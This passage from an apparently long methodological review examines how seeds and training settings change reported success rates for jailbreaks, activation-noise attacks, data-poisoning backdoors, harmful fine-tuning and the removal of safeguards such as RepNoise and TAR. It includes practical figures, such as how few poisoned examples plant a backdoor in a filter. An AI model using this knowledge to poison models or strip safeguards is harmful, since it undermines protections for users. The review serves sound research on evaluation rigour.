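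*MIXAT* also compares the published CAT model with a copy that the researchers retrained from public code. On the retrained copy, PAIR's success rate rose from 42.5% to 55.0%, while that of PAP, an attack based on persuasive rephrasing, fell from 40.0% to 25.0%. Retraining may not have caused these changes, since success rates varied by similar or larger amounts when the attacks were rerun on the published model.

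Random noise also produced a large spread in success rates in another study. In *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) added noise to the internal activations of open models as they generated answers, without changing the prompt or the trained weights. They tried the attack at every layer on 100 harmful requests and reported the success rate at the most vulnerable layer. In an appendix, they repeated this with three seeds on two versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The rates were 42%, 56% and 65% on the Instruct version, which has had safety training, and 66%, 60% and 55% on the base version.

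The main experiments use only the first of the three seeds, which gave the lowest attack success rate on the Instruct version and the highest on the base version. The base version looks easier to attack by 24 points with that seed, but the Instruct version looks easier by 10 points with the third.

Gu and colleagues describe this variability as not substantial, but it affects one of their main comparisons. They also built a stronger attack that calculates a direction for the disturbance instead of drawing it at random. In their main results, which use the default seed for random noise, the calculated attack doubles the success rate on the Instruct version, from 41% to 82%. But random noise averages 54% over three seeds, which reduces the gain from 41 points to 28. On the base version, the calculated attack scores 64%, which is below the 69% for random noise with the default seed but above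 its three-seed average of 60%.

The five *SALSA* runs varied much less, but the attack almost always succeeded against the model they targeted. A request counted as a success if any of 100 generated prompts worked. The success rate was 100% on two other open models, where no variation between seeds is visible. Variation would be easier to see on OpenAI's GPT-4o, where the attack succeeded on 45% of requests. The researchers did not repeat that test because each extra seed would have required 10,000 paid responses.

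The table brings these results together. Standard deviations are in percentage points.

| Study | Attack and victim | What changed | Runs | Success rate (%) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirkson and colleagues | Synonyms near names, BERT, CoNLL-2003 | Victim seed | 3 | Mean 36.3 | 0.6 (meaning of ± not stated) |
| Same | Same attack, three other datasets | Victim seed | 3 each | Means 20.2 to 42.2 | 0.4 to 0.9 (same caveat) |
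| Same | Replaced names, BERT, CoNLL-2003 | Victim seed and candidate names | 3 | Mean 97.5 | 0.04 (same caveat) |
| Di Giovanni and Brambilla | Saved strings, BERT, CoLA | Victim seed | 4 new victims | About 99, or 40 with high confidence | Not given |
| Same | Saved strings, BERT, MRPC | Victim seed | 4 new victims | About 97, or 60 with high confidence | Not given |
| Khan and P | Planted sentences, Laya | Victim seed | 2 | 31.2, 29.5 | 1.2 |
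| *MIXAT* | PAIR, undefended Zephyr-7B | Attack and judging | 3 | 97.5, 90.0, 95.0 | 3.8 |
| Same | PAIR, CAT version | Attack and judging | 3 | 42.5, 17.5, 5.0 | 19.1 |
| Same | TAP, CAT version | Attack and judging | 3 | 42.5, 27.5, 47.5 | 10.4 |
| Same | AutoDAN, CAT version | Attack and judging | 3 | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 0 |
| Same | PAIR, MixAT version | Attack and judging | 3 | 0, 2.5, 2.5 | 1.4 |
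| Same | PAIR, retrained MixAT version | Victim seed, attack and judging | 3 | 2.5, 0, 7.5 | 3.8 |
| Gu and colleagues | Internal noise at the weakest layer, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Attack seed | 3 | 42, 56, 65 | 12 |
| Same | Same attack, base version | Attack seed | 3 | 66, 60, 55 | 6 |
| Same | Success at any layer, Instruct version | Attack seed | 3 | 92, 98, 96 | 3 |
| *SALSA* | Generated prompts, Llama-2-13b-chat | Attack seed | 5 | Mean 98.6 | 1.1 |

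These figures do not prove that rerunning an attack generally changes results more than retraining the victim model. The clean measurements of victim variance come from fixed attacks on classifiers, with hundreds of inputs, while the measurements of attack variance come from models that write text, with only 40 to 100 requests. A direct comparison would require retraining a chat model several times and attacking every copy with the same fixed prompts, which none of the six studies did.

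### Why the spread shrinks near 0% and 100%

As the *SALSA* runs illustrate, a success rate has little room to rise near 100% or to fall near 0%. Part of the variation between runs comes from chance on individual inputs. For a success rate p on n inputs, the standard deviation of this part is at most the sampling error, √(p(1 − p)/n), which is largest when p is 50%. Another part comes from changes that affect every input at once, such as a slightly weaker victim model. Such a change alters the outcome only for inputs on which the attack barely succeeded or barely failed, and there are usually fewer of those when the success rate is near 0% or 100%.

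The table below shows both effects. The last column assumes that a weaker victim raises the odds of success (successes divided by failures) by 20%.

| Success rate | Deviation from luck, 100 inputs | Rise if the odds increase by 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 points | 4.5 points |
| 80% | 4.0 points | 2.8 points |
| 90% | 3.0 points | 1.5 points |
| 99% | 1.0 point | 0.2 points |

A small spread near 100% is weak evidence that an attack is stable. In Dirkson and colleagues' disease dataset, replacing the names succeeded 99.2% of the time with a spread of 0.11 points, while changing the surrounding words succeeded 20.2% of the time with a spread of 0.44 points. Only 0.8% of names survived the first attack, and its spread is about a seventh of that share. For the second attack, the spread is less than a hundredth of the share that survived. The first result is therefore the less certain measure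 of how often a model withstands an attack.

Middling success rates can vary widely, but they don't always. Dirkson and colleagues' attack had a success rate of 36.3% that barely changed between victims. When they removed the step that ranks words by importance, the rate fell to 9.5% and the spread grew much wider, to 4.3 points. *MIXAT* concludes that randomness most affects models with intermediate success rates, but whether a model's rate is intermediate also depends on the attack. On the same CAT version where PAIR's success rate ranged over 37.5 points, another jailbreak, AutoDAN, scored 2.5% three times in a row.

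A single run is most likely to mislead when a defence works part of the time. Readers also most need an accurate number in these cases, because a model that always or never fails is easy to classify from one run.

### What three runs can establish

Most of the standard deviations above come from three runs, which are too few for a good estimate. If results are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could plausibly be between about half and six times the observed one. The table gives the 95% confidence interval as a multiple of the observed standard deviation.

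| Runs | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 32 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.8 |

Because the interval is so lopsided, a wide spread is more informative than a narrow one. PAIR's deviation of 19.1 points on the CAT version implies a true value of at least 10, and its 12 points on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct imply at least 6. Khan and P's estimate of 1.2 points for the victim comes from only two seeds, so the true deviation could be far larger.

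On its own, the 0.6 points that Dirkson and colleagues report on CoNLL-2003 is consistent with a true standard deviation of 3.8. But they ran the synonym attack on eight combinations of model and dataset, with three victims each. If ± is a standard deviation and the true value is similar across the eight, combining them gives an estimate of 0.7 points, with an interval from 0.5 to 1.0. Even if ± is a standard error, the upper limit is only 1.8. A few runs in each of many settings can therefore estimate the usual spread quite well, though they could still miss a rare failed run.

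Five runs are better than three but can still understate how much results vary. *SALSA* reports 96% in its main results for a victim whose five repeated runs averaged 98.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. Each run used 100 requests, so every score is a whole percentage, and no set of five scores that includes 96 has both that average and so low a deviation. The 96% must therefore come from a sixth run, and including it raises the standard deviation to about 1.5 points.

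## How much results vary for backdoor attacks

How much backdoor attack results vary between runs depends largely on how much of the training data the attacker alters. When many examples are altered, the attack's success rate is close to 100% on nearly every retrained victim model. With fewer altered examples, one recipe produced success rates of 3% and 58% from different seeds.

### What the seed decides

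A backdoor attack works through training, so every retrained victim model is also a new attempt at the attack. With a test-time attack, researchers can keep the attack fixed while they retrain the victim, as Dirkson and colleagues did. Chance plays little part after backdoor training, when researchers add the trigger to test inputs and count how often the model gives the attacker's output.

In a backdoor attack, the seed controls the initial weights and the order of the data, as in ordinary training, but it often also determines which training examples the attacker alters, or poisons. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that are poisoned.

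In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to an example and changes its label, so a negative film review might carry the trigger and the label "positive". In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to reviews that are already correctly labelled positive, and the model learns to associate the trigger with that label. A person checking the data is less likely to notice a clean-label attack, but Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, note that these attacks generally need higher poisoning rates. On film reviews, they used a rate of 0.5% for a dirty-label attack and 5% for clean-label ones. Even at 5%, the success rate on a small model was 71%, 85% or 94%, depending on the trigger word.

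Clean-label attacks are therefore more likely to have middling success rates, which leave the most room for variation. In the clean-label attacks that Kirci and Gursoy studied, success depended heavily on which examples were poisoned, so a seed that selects those examples can probably change the success rate a good deal.

### A threshold seen with one seed and with three

The most detailed measurements are in Lelle's (2026) *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*. A LoRA adapter is a small file of added weights that users download and combine with a public model. Lelle trained adapters that turn Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model, into a filter that detects prompt injections, which are inputs written to hijack a language model. If the backdoor works, the filter labels an injection as harmless whenever the trigger is present.

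Lelle added between 0 and 50 poisoned examples to a clean training set of 546. The attack success rate is the share of 60 test injections carrying the trigger that the filter labelled harmless or failed to label.

Lelle first used one seed and found a success rate of at most 1.7% with up to 10 poisoned examples and 100% with 25 or more. As Lelle points out, results from one seed cannot distinguish a sharp threshold from a gradual rise with a lot of variation between runs. Lelle therefore trained 30 more adapters, using three seeds for each number of poisoned examples from 15 to 24.

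| Poisoned examples | Runs | Average success rate (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.7 | – |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | – |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | – |
| 10 | 1 | 1.7 | – |
| 15 | 3 | 31.1 | 8.6 |
| 16 | 3 | 30.6 | 6.8 |
| 17 | 3 | 39.4 | 7.9 |
| 18 | 3 | 45.6 | 13.9 |
| 19 | 3 | 56.1 | 5.5 |
| 20 | 3 | 72.8 | 17.1 |
| 21 | 3 | 78.9 | 15.5 |
| 22 | 3 | 68.9 | 21.7 |
| 23 | 3 | 91.7 | 2.4 |
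| 24 | 3 | 93.9 | 6.4 |
| 25 | 1 | 100 | – |
| 50 | 1 | 100 | – |

The average rises gradually, and most individual adapters must have had a backdoor that worked some of the time. If every seed instead jumped from 0% to 100% at a different count, the average could still rise gradually, but the deviation across seeds would be close to 50 points wherever the average is near 50%. The largest observed deviation is 21.7 points.

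The published standard deviations are slightly too small because they appear to have been calculated by dividing by the number of runs instead of one less, as is usual for a sample. With three runs, correcting this makes each deviation 22% larger. After correction, the typical deviation is about 10 points at counts of 15 to 17, 19 points at 18 to 22, and 6 points at 23 and 24. Lelle chose these ranges after seeing the results, which exaggerates the contrast a little. Chance variation across 60 inputs would account for at most 6.5 points, so the variation in the middle group must come mainly from training.

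The apparent fall from 78.9% to 68.9% between 21 and 22 poisoned examples could easily be due to chance, because the standard error of that difference is about 19 points.

Lelle concludes that the results vary because some choices of poisoned examples implant the backdoor more effectively than others. Kirci and Gursoy's results make this plausible, but Lelle's experiment cannot show it because a single seed controlled the choice of examples, the adapter's initial weights and the order of the data. Separating these effects would require adapters trained on the same poisoned examples but with different initial weights and data orders.

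None of this was visible in the filter's ordinary accuracy, which averaged between 94.5% and 96.8% at every count from 15 to 24, with a deviation below 2 points.

### How far the 100% can be trusted

The 100% attack success reported for 25 poisoned examples comes from one adapter. A later comparison in the paper presents it as an average over seeds, but that figure combines the single run with an extrapolation from the results at 23 and 24 examples. Since the three adapters trained with 24 averaged 93.9%, the true average at 25 could well be a few points below 100%.

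The adapter's own success rate is also somewhat uncertain. In a separate experiment on 30 triggered inputs, the same adapter succeeded 73.3% of the time. Lelle suggests that the smaller sample partly explains the lower rate. But if those inputs came from the original 60, all of them should have succeeded again, and if they were new, the probability of all eight failures falling in the smaller sample by chance is less than 1 in 10,000. Something else about the test or the inputs probably differed.

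The uncertainty is clearer with another model, Meta's small Llama 3.2 1B. Three adapters trained with 25 poisoned examples and the same settings had an average attack success rate of 70.6%. Lelle tested each adapter twice. The weakest reached only 27% to 30%, the best reached 88% to 97%, and the third reached 72% in one test and 90% in the other, a difference of 11 inputs out of 60. A trigger with different wording averaged 79.4% on the original model.

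The larger Qwen 2.5 7B needed fewer poisoned examples.

| Poisoned examples | Runs | Average success rate (%) | Range (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6.1 | 1.7 to 11.7 |
| 5 | 3 | 25.6 | 3.3 to 58.3 |
| 7 | 3 | 66.1 | 58.3 to 78.3 |
| 10 | 3 | 85.0 | 75.0 to 98.3 |
| 15 | 3 | 96.1 | 91.7 to 100 |

Lelle's list of main contributions gives the success rate at five poisoned examples as 58%, the highest of the three runs and more than twice their average. It comes from seed 42, which was used for all the single-run results for this model, so Lelle probably did not choose it for being high. The figure still makes the attack look much stronger than it usually is with five examples. The broader conclusion that the larger model is easier to poison does not depend on this figure, because at 15 poisoned examples the success rate averages 96.1% for the larger model and 31.1% for the smaller, over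 three seeds each.

### When the seed changes the attacker's target

An older study found a different effect of the seed. In *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) planted a backdoor in pretrained models before any fine-tuning. Each of six triggers made the model produce a fixed internal output. A user who downloads the model then adds a classification layer with random initial weights and fine-tunes everything on clean data. The attacker doesn't know which label that layer will assign to each trigger's fixed output.

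Changing the fine-tuning seed changed which label a trigger produced, so the same trigger could make one victim model classify every review as positive and another classify every review as negative. A researcher who fixed the intended label in advance would sometimes record a complete failure even though the trigger fully controlled the model's output. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by working out each trigger's label after training.

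These attack success rates come from fine-tuning with five seeds on three tasks. Reporting only the most successful trigger for each label raises the rates. On BERT, one label in each task averaged at least 99.2%, with a deviation of 1.2 points or less. The other label averaged 92% to 93%, with deviations of 13.7 to 16.2 points.

The largest of those deviations is for a task of detecting toxic posts, where the attack's success rate averaged 91.9%. Four runs at 100% and one at about 60% would produce these figures. If that is what happened, a researcher who made one run would have had four chances in five of reporting a rate 8 points too high and one chance in five of reporting a rate 32 points too low. A single run would still be right on average, but it would usually overstate the attack's success rate, even if nobody had selected it for its result.

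For comparison, Zhang and colleagues also poisoned the fine-tuning data directly. On BERT, this attack succeeded with all five seeds for both labels on all three tasks.

### Training settings can push either way

Zhang and colleagues also varied the user's fine-tuning learning rate. The backdoor in BERT survived less often as the rate increased, although high rates could also reduce ordinary accuracy.

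In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo on data in which some examples taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack needed 90 poisoned examples to exceed 80% success at the lowest learning rate, but 20 at a rate 16 times higher.

The two results are compatible because the poisoning happened at different stages. Souly and colleagues poisoned the fine-tuning data, so a higher learning rate helped the model learn the backdoor. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the model already had the backdoor and the fine-tuning data were clean, so a higher rate helped to overwrite it. A paper that tests only one learning rate could overstate or understate how well an attack works, depending on when the poisoning took place.

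Attack success also depends on the rank of the LoRA adapter, which sets the size of the added matrices. Lelle's main experiments used rank 16. With 25 poisoned examples, three seeds gave success rates between 51.7% and 55.0% at rank 8, and all three gave 100% at rank 32. Ordinary accuracy was about 96% at either rank, so a developer would have no reason to notice the difference.

Training settings also affect whether anyone detects the backdoor. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) trained backdoored classifiers under three settings that differed in poisoning rate, learning rate and number of epochs. The moderate setting resembles the one detection benchmarks use. The conservative setting used lower poisoning and learning rates, and the aggressive one used a higher learning rate and far more epochs.

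They then tried three detectors, one of which, called Meta Classifier, looks for unusual statistics in a model's weights. On the hate-speech dataset HSOL, with RoBERTa-large as the victim model, it detected all of the moderately trained backdoors, 89% of the conservative ones and none of the aggressive ones. The attacks' success rates were 100%, 92% and 100%, respectively. On a smaller RoBERTa, conservative and aggressive training both made the backdoor harder to detect than moderate training did in 12 of 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector.

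A benchmark built with the usual training settings overstates how well detectors work, which makes backdoor attacks look weaker than they are. In the same study, Yan and colleagues stopped training in the moderate and conservative settings once the attack success rate reached 70%. The published rates for those settings, mostly between 74% and 98%, therefore partly reflect when training stopped and do not measure how strong the backdoor could become.

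Variation between seeds can also make a detector less accurate. Lelle built a detector that, like Meta Classifier, examines only the weights. On the 1.5B model, it separated 30 poisoned adapters from four clean ones without error. On the 7B model, it ranked a poisoned adapter above a clean one only about 64% of the time (guessing would give 50%). The weights differed more between seeds than between clean and poisoned adapters.

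### Experiments on either side of the threshold

Souly and colleagues' main experiment is by far the largest of those discussed here. They trained 72 models from scratch, using three seeds for each of 24 set-ups. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger. They measured this by the rise in perplexity, or how unpredictable a text is, and counted a rise above 50 as success.

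In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every model size with 250 or 500, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. They plot the lowest and highest of the three runs but give no standard deviations. With 500 documents, these ranges overlap across model sizes throughout training. Souly and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs is nearly constant, regardless of the amount of clean data.

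The evidence that 250 documents are enough is strong, because the results are far above the cutoff for success. The threshold itself is known less exactly. If it were 110 documents for one model and 240 for another, both attacks would fail at 100 and succeed at 250. The overlapping curves suggest that the differences between models are smaller than that, but three widely spaced counts cannot measure them.

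In the smaller fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues tested closer to the threshold, where results varied. With 1,000 training examples for GPT-3.5-turbo, they ran most conditions twice, but did three runs each at 30, 40, 50 and 60 poisoned examples, partly because the results varied more. With 100,000 training examples, where each run cost more, they did two runs each at 40, 50 and 60 poisoned examples and one for every other condition. They added runs where they were most useful, but two or three runs are still very few.

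The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct come from five runs per condition, with the median highlighted. Using the median keeps one odd run from distorting the result, but it can hide a lot of variation near a threshold. For example, if the backdoor works in three runs and fails in two, the median is a successful run.

Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, tested whether the number of poisoned examples needed also stays nearly constant for the filters that AI companies use to block dangerous requests. In research at Anthropic, they fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on about 8,000, 16,500 or 33,000 examples, with 0, 8, 16 or 32 poisoned ones added. They ran three trials per condition, each with new examples to poison and, except at the largest size, new training data. With 32 poisoned examples, the backdoor worked nearly 100% of the time at all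 three sizes. Bowers and colleagues give no standard deviations, but they plot every trial separately, so readers can see how much the trials differ.

The researchers then repeated the experiment on one of Anthropic's internal classifiers, running a single trial for each number of poisoned examples. The backdoor worked on 100 of 100 test inputs with 128 poisoned examples, and on 67 of 100 with 32. The lower figure is consistent with the earlier result because the internal training data also included correctly labelled counterexamples with altered versions of the trigger. In the first experiment, similar counterexamples had raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 32 to 256.

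A reader learns much less from a single trial when the success rate is 67% than when it is 100%. At 67%, the sampling error on 100 inputs is 4.7 points. If retraining this classifier caused as much variation as Lelle found in the middle of the threshold, the total standard deviation would be about 20 points, and the average success rate across training runs with 32 poisoned examples could easily be 50% or 85%.

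### Why the threshold is the least stable place

A simple approximation accounts for most of this pattern. Suppose a lucky seed has the same effect as a few extra poisoned examples, perhaps because it draws more instructive ones. Then:

spread in success rate ≈ rise in success rate per extra poisoned example × spread between seeds, counted in poisoned examples

In Lelle's 1.5B experiment, the average success rate rose from 39.4% at 17 poisoned examples to 78.9% at 21, or about 10 points per example. In that range, a seed that helps the attack as much as two extra poisoned examples would raise the success rate by about 20 points. The same seed would barely change the rate at five examples, where the attack fails, or at 50, where the rate has leveled off.

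The approximation does not cover every case. Lelle's rank-8 adapters succeeded about half the time, but their results differed by only two test inputs out of 60. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues' backdoor usually succeeded completely but seems to have partly failed with one seed in five. If one seed in five fails, an experiment with three seeds would miss the failure about half the time (0.8³ = 51%).

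The threshold also changes with the model, the learning rate and the adapter's rank, so readers cannot tell from the number of poisoned examples alone whether an experiment is safely past it. Twenty-five poisoned examples gave nearly complete attack success on Qwen 2.5 1.5B at rank 16, but success rates from 27% to 97% on Llama 3.2 1B.

Single runs are least reliable for claims about the smallest amount of poisoned data that works, because finding that amount means testing where the success rate rises fastest. Such claims are common because a small number makes an attack more alarming. One successful run can show that a backdoor can work with five poisoned examples, but measuring how often it works takes many runs.

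## How fine-tuning settings change the measured result

Changing either the seed or a hyperparameter can change a result substantially, but the two need separate treatment. Seeds are arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect seed 17 to beat seed 42, and a lucky seed on one model will not help on the next. Runs that differ only in their seeds are like random draws from one population, so their mean and standard deviation estimate those of that population.

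Researchers choose the learning rate and the number of epochs, and they tune them because their effects usually carry over from one run to the next. An average over settings depends on which settings the researcher included. If an attack succeeds 90% of the time at one setting and 10% at three others, the average is 30%. Adding three more settings at 10% lowers it to about 21%, although the attack is the same. Listing the result for each setting is therefore more useful than reporting a mean.

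It also matters who chooses the fine-tuning settings. When an attacker only rewords inputs, the classifier's developer has already chosen the settings, and the attacker can't change them. In a fine-tuning attack, the attacker chooses them. Backdoor attacks can involve both parties, which is why a higher learning rate strengthened one backdoor attack in the previous section and weakened another.

### Classifiers that only look robust

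*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) showed that some training choices make a classifier look much harder to attack than it is. TextFooler and similar attacks choose which words to replace by measuring how much the model's confidence shifts when a word is changed. If the model gives every answer nearly 100% confidence, those shifts become too small to guide the search.

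A classifier computes a score for each label and turns the scores into confidences:

confidence in label c = exp(score of c ÷ T) / sum over all labels of exp(score ÷ T)

T is a temperature, normally 1. Lowering it pushes the confidence in the top label towards 100% but never changes which label is on top. Suppose two labels have scores 2 points apart, and replacing one word narrows the gap to 1 point. At T = 1, confidence falls from 88% to 73%, a clear sign that the word matters. At T = 0.1, it falls from almost exactly 100% to 99.995%.

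Raina and colleagues made DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, extremely confident in its predictions on Rotten Tomatoes film reviews. Its ordinary accuracy stayed at 89.0%, but its accuracy under the TextFooler attack rose from 17.8% to 54.4%, so the attack success rate fell from 80% to 39%.

They then calibrated a copy of the model by adjusting the temperature so that its confidence roughly matched how often it was right. They ran the attack on the copy and tested the resulting texts on the overconfident original, whose accuracy dropped back to 17.8%. The two versions give every text the same label, so the original was as fragile as the copy.

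Fine-tuning settings can inflate measured robustness by accident. Gradient normalisation, which rescales every training update to the same size, made the models overconfident. With it, an ordinarily trained DeBERTa kept 47.2% accuracy under TextFooler, and a model hardened with a method borrowed from image recognition kept 56.5%. Calibration lowered these figures to 18.8% and 18.4%. The hardening method had no measurable benefit against this attack, although without calibration, it would have appeared to triple the model's resistance.

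Overconfidence can also look like a seed effect. For one version of the hardening method, accuracy under an attack that misspells words averaged 54.0% with a spread of ±26.2 points. After calibration, it averaged 28.0% with a spread of ±4.3 points. Probably only some of the training runs ended up overconfident. The larger spread mostly reflected how well the attack could search and gave little information about how fragile the models were.

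Some settings change how vulnerable a classifier is to attack. When Raina and colleagues raised the temperature during training, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 18.8% to 26.8%, even after calibration, while ordinary accuracy fell by one point. The attack success rate therefore fell from 79% to 69%.

### Learning rate and epochs in classifiers

Raina and colleagues did not test whether ordinary changes to the learning rate or the number of epochs have similar effects. We found no study from 2025 or 2026 that varied either setting for a text classifier and then measured attack success. The closest evidence is older or comes from other kinds of experiment, and the results are mixed.

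*Improving robustness of language models from a geometry-aware perspective* (2022) examines adversarial training, in which a model learns from examples altered to fool it. More epochs made the model more robust. The step size acts as a learning rate for the alterations, and a larger step raised accuracy under the TextFooler attack but lowered it under TextBugger and BAE. A researcher who tested only one attack could therefore have recommended either a large or a small step, depending on the attack.

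A similar split appears in image classifiers. According to *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025), lowering the learning rate improved robustness by up to 64% against transfer attacks, which use one model to create altered inputs for attacking another. Raising the rate improved robustness by up to 28% against query attacks, which repeatedly test inputs on the victim model. This result may not carry over to text attacks such as TextFooler, which also query the victim, because words cannot change by tiny amounts as pixels can.

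Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains*, compared published classifiers with the models they were fine-tuned from. They attacked 20 models from Hugging Face with six methods. Fine-tuning raised the attack success rate by an average of 12.6% for models with BERT's architecture. The rate tended to fall for models based on Electra, another pretrained model. The developers had used different data and settings, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one setting.

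### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Fraser and colleagues studied settings and seeds together in accidental fine-tuning attacks. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two harmless question-and-answer datasets, Dolly and Alpaca. They trained each model on each dataset with five seeds and saved a copy after each of five epochs, which gave 100 versions. A control experiment brought the total to 150.

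They gave each version 440 harmful requests and used another model to judge which ones that version fulfilled. The share fulfilled, which they call harmfulness, is an attack success rate. It rose substantially in all four pairings of model and dataset. The size of the increase depended partly on the seed. In the most extreme case, Llama trained on Dolly for four epochs scored from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds.

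The figures appear to be from the tests at temperature 0.7, so output sampling probably accounts for some of that gap. With 440 requests, sampling could add a standard deviation of up to 2.0 points, and five runs would then typically span nearly 5 points. The observed gap is 9 points, but it is the widest among 20 combinations of model, dataset and epoch, so part of the excess comes from selecting the largest gap.

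A 9-point gap doesn't cast doubt on the main finding, but it is large enough to change the outcome of finer comparisons. On average, the Llama models were more harmful at temperature 0.7 than at 0, but the results for individual seeds overlapped so much that, as Fraser and colleagues point out, a researcher with only one fine-tuned model might have concluded the opposite.

The number of epochs can also change the result. One earlier study found slightly less harm after five epochs than after one, while another found that harm generally grew with training. In Fraser and colleagues' four pairings, harmfulness either kept rising or stayed at its new high level. Their results are averaged over five seeds, which makes them better evidence than a single run, but they cover only two small models.

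In the control experiment, Llama was trained on its own answers to the same questions. Harmfulness was much lower than with the human-written answers, and on the Dolly questions the model became safer after the first epoch but ended slightly less safe than it began. Fine-tuning therefore always raised harmfulness in the four main pairings, but not in all 150 versions. Since the settings were the same, the control also suggests that the new content of the training data causes most of the increase in harmfulness.

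*DataRx* (2026) tested models fine-tuned for particular tasks and suggests that earlier work may have underestimated the loss of safety because it used conservative learning rates and models with stronger safety training. Mistral, which had the weakest safety training of the models compared, became much less safe even at the conservative rate. Higher learning rates generally gave better accuracy on the task itself, so developers would have a reason to use them even if they had no interest in removing safeguards.

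### Two safeguards, tested again

Anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public, so researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) proposed RepNoise, which trains a model so that its internal activations on harmful text resemble random noise. This should make harmful behaviour hard to relearn. Another safeguard, TAR, suppresses a model's hazardous knowledge, then trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks.

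The two teams measured success differently. For RepNoise, the harmfulness score is the average of a classifier's ratings, from 0 to 1, of the model's answers to harmful questions. TAR uses accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing gives 25%. In both cases, a higher figure after fine-tuning means a more successful attack, though neither measure is an attack success rate.

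Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated the evaluations on the models the two teams had released. The RepNoise team's code trained on the harmful examples in a fixed order, so every repetition gave the same result. As a small first change, Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack with five seeds.

The published results for RepNoise and TAR were real, but they understated what the same attacks could do. The RepNoise scores fell within the range of the five runs, but at two of the three learning rates, the most harmful run scored almost the same as an attack on a model with no safeguard. The TAR team had reported that two attacks failed completely and a third restored accuracy to about 45%. Those figures were also within the range of the new runs, but the best of five runs exceeded 60% for all three attacks,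 close to the model's accuracy before TAR.

The table adds the effects of further changes.

| Change to the evaluation | RepNoise | TAR |
|---|---|---|
| None (original papers) | Harmfulness of 0.08 to 0.13 after attack | Two attacks fail, one reaches about 45% |
| Shuffled data, five seeds | Highest scores match the unprotected model at two of three learning rates | Best run above 60% for each of three attacks |
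| Standard training software | As vulnerable as the unprotected model, with less variation between runs | Attacks generally more successful and more stable |
| Slightly different attack settings | 0.74 in a stronger attack that Rosati and colleagues tried | An attack that sometimes failed now consistently restores most of the accuracy |
| Different question format, no attack | Not applicable | From about 25% to above 45% on the first release, no such rise on the second |
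| Fine-tuning on harmless data | 100 examples restore much of the harmful behaviour | Most of the accuracy returns |

The change of software causes the most trouble for anyone comparing papers. For RepNoise, Qi and colleagues kept the same model, data and hyperparameters but replaced the original team's training program with a widely used one. The two programs differed slightly in how they calculated the training objective and updated the weights. A paper could therefore list every hyperparameter and still omit a detail that decides whether the attack works.

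TAR's results probably varied because, under some of the original settings, the attacker's training became unstable in its first few steps. This apparently damaged the model so badly that it could not recover the hazardous knowledge. These were failed training runs like the ones Dodge and colleagues saw when they fine-tuned BERT. A failed run makes a model look worse in an ordinary experiment, but it makes a safeguard look better when the run is an attack on that safeguard.

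The results with harmless data also cast doubt on whether the safeguards remove dangerous knowledge, because training on unrelated material could not bring back knowledge that was gone. Qi and colleagues conclude that both safeguards leave the knowledge in place and make it harder to reach. Rosati and colleagues had described RepNoise as resistant to harmless fine-tuning, but their own figures are mixed. After training on Alpaca, the protected model's harmfulness rose from 1.16 to 2.13 on a five-point scale, while the unprotected model's rose from 1.02 to 1.68.

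### What the RepNoise team found with other seeds

In an appendix, Rosati and colleagues report the harmfulness score for three seeds under three attacks of increasing strength. The seeds apparently controlled the training of the safeguard. These scores give a reason for caution that is missing from the main results.

| Attack | Seed 7 | Seed 17 | Seed 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
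| Middle | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.13 |
| Strongest | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The main results use seed 42, the only one of the three seeds with which the safeguard withstood every attack. Under the strongest attack, the score was 0.12 with seed 42, but the average across all three seeds was 0.54, and an unprotected model scored 0.73. With the other two seeds, the safeguard gave no protection against that attack.

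Rosati and colleagues write that they left averages over seeds out of the main paper because the method was so sensitive. They write that the seeds "were cherry-picked", but they probably meant "were not", because they explain that they used the standard seed of 42 throughout. The appendix also contradicts itself about seed 17, which the text describes as resisting attacks that succeed in the table. The table may therefore contain an error, but seed 7 alone shows that the protection could fail.

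The safeguard's own settings mattered just as much. Doubling the learning rate used to build it raised harmfulness under the strongest attack from 0.12 to 0.74, and a second epoch of safeguard training raised it to 0.78. These results are less of a problem because a developer can avoid settings that don't work.

A developer needs to release only one protected model, so they could build ten with different seeds, attack them all and release the one that holds up best. Here the seed can be tuned like any other setting, as Bethard argues for ordinary models. But the developer cannot choose the attacker's seed. When Qi and colleagues attacked the released RepNoise model, reshuffling the harmful data was enough to break it.

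### Longer attacks and wider searches

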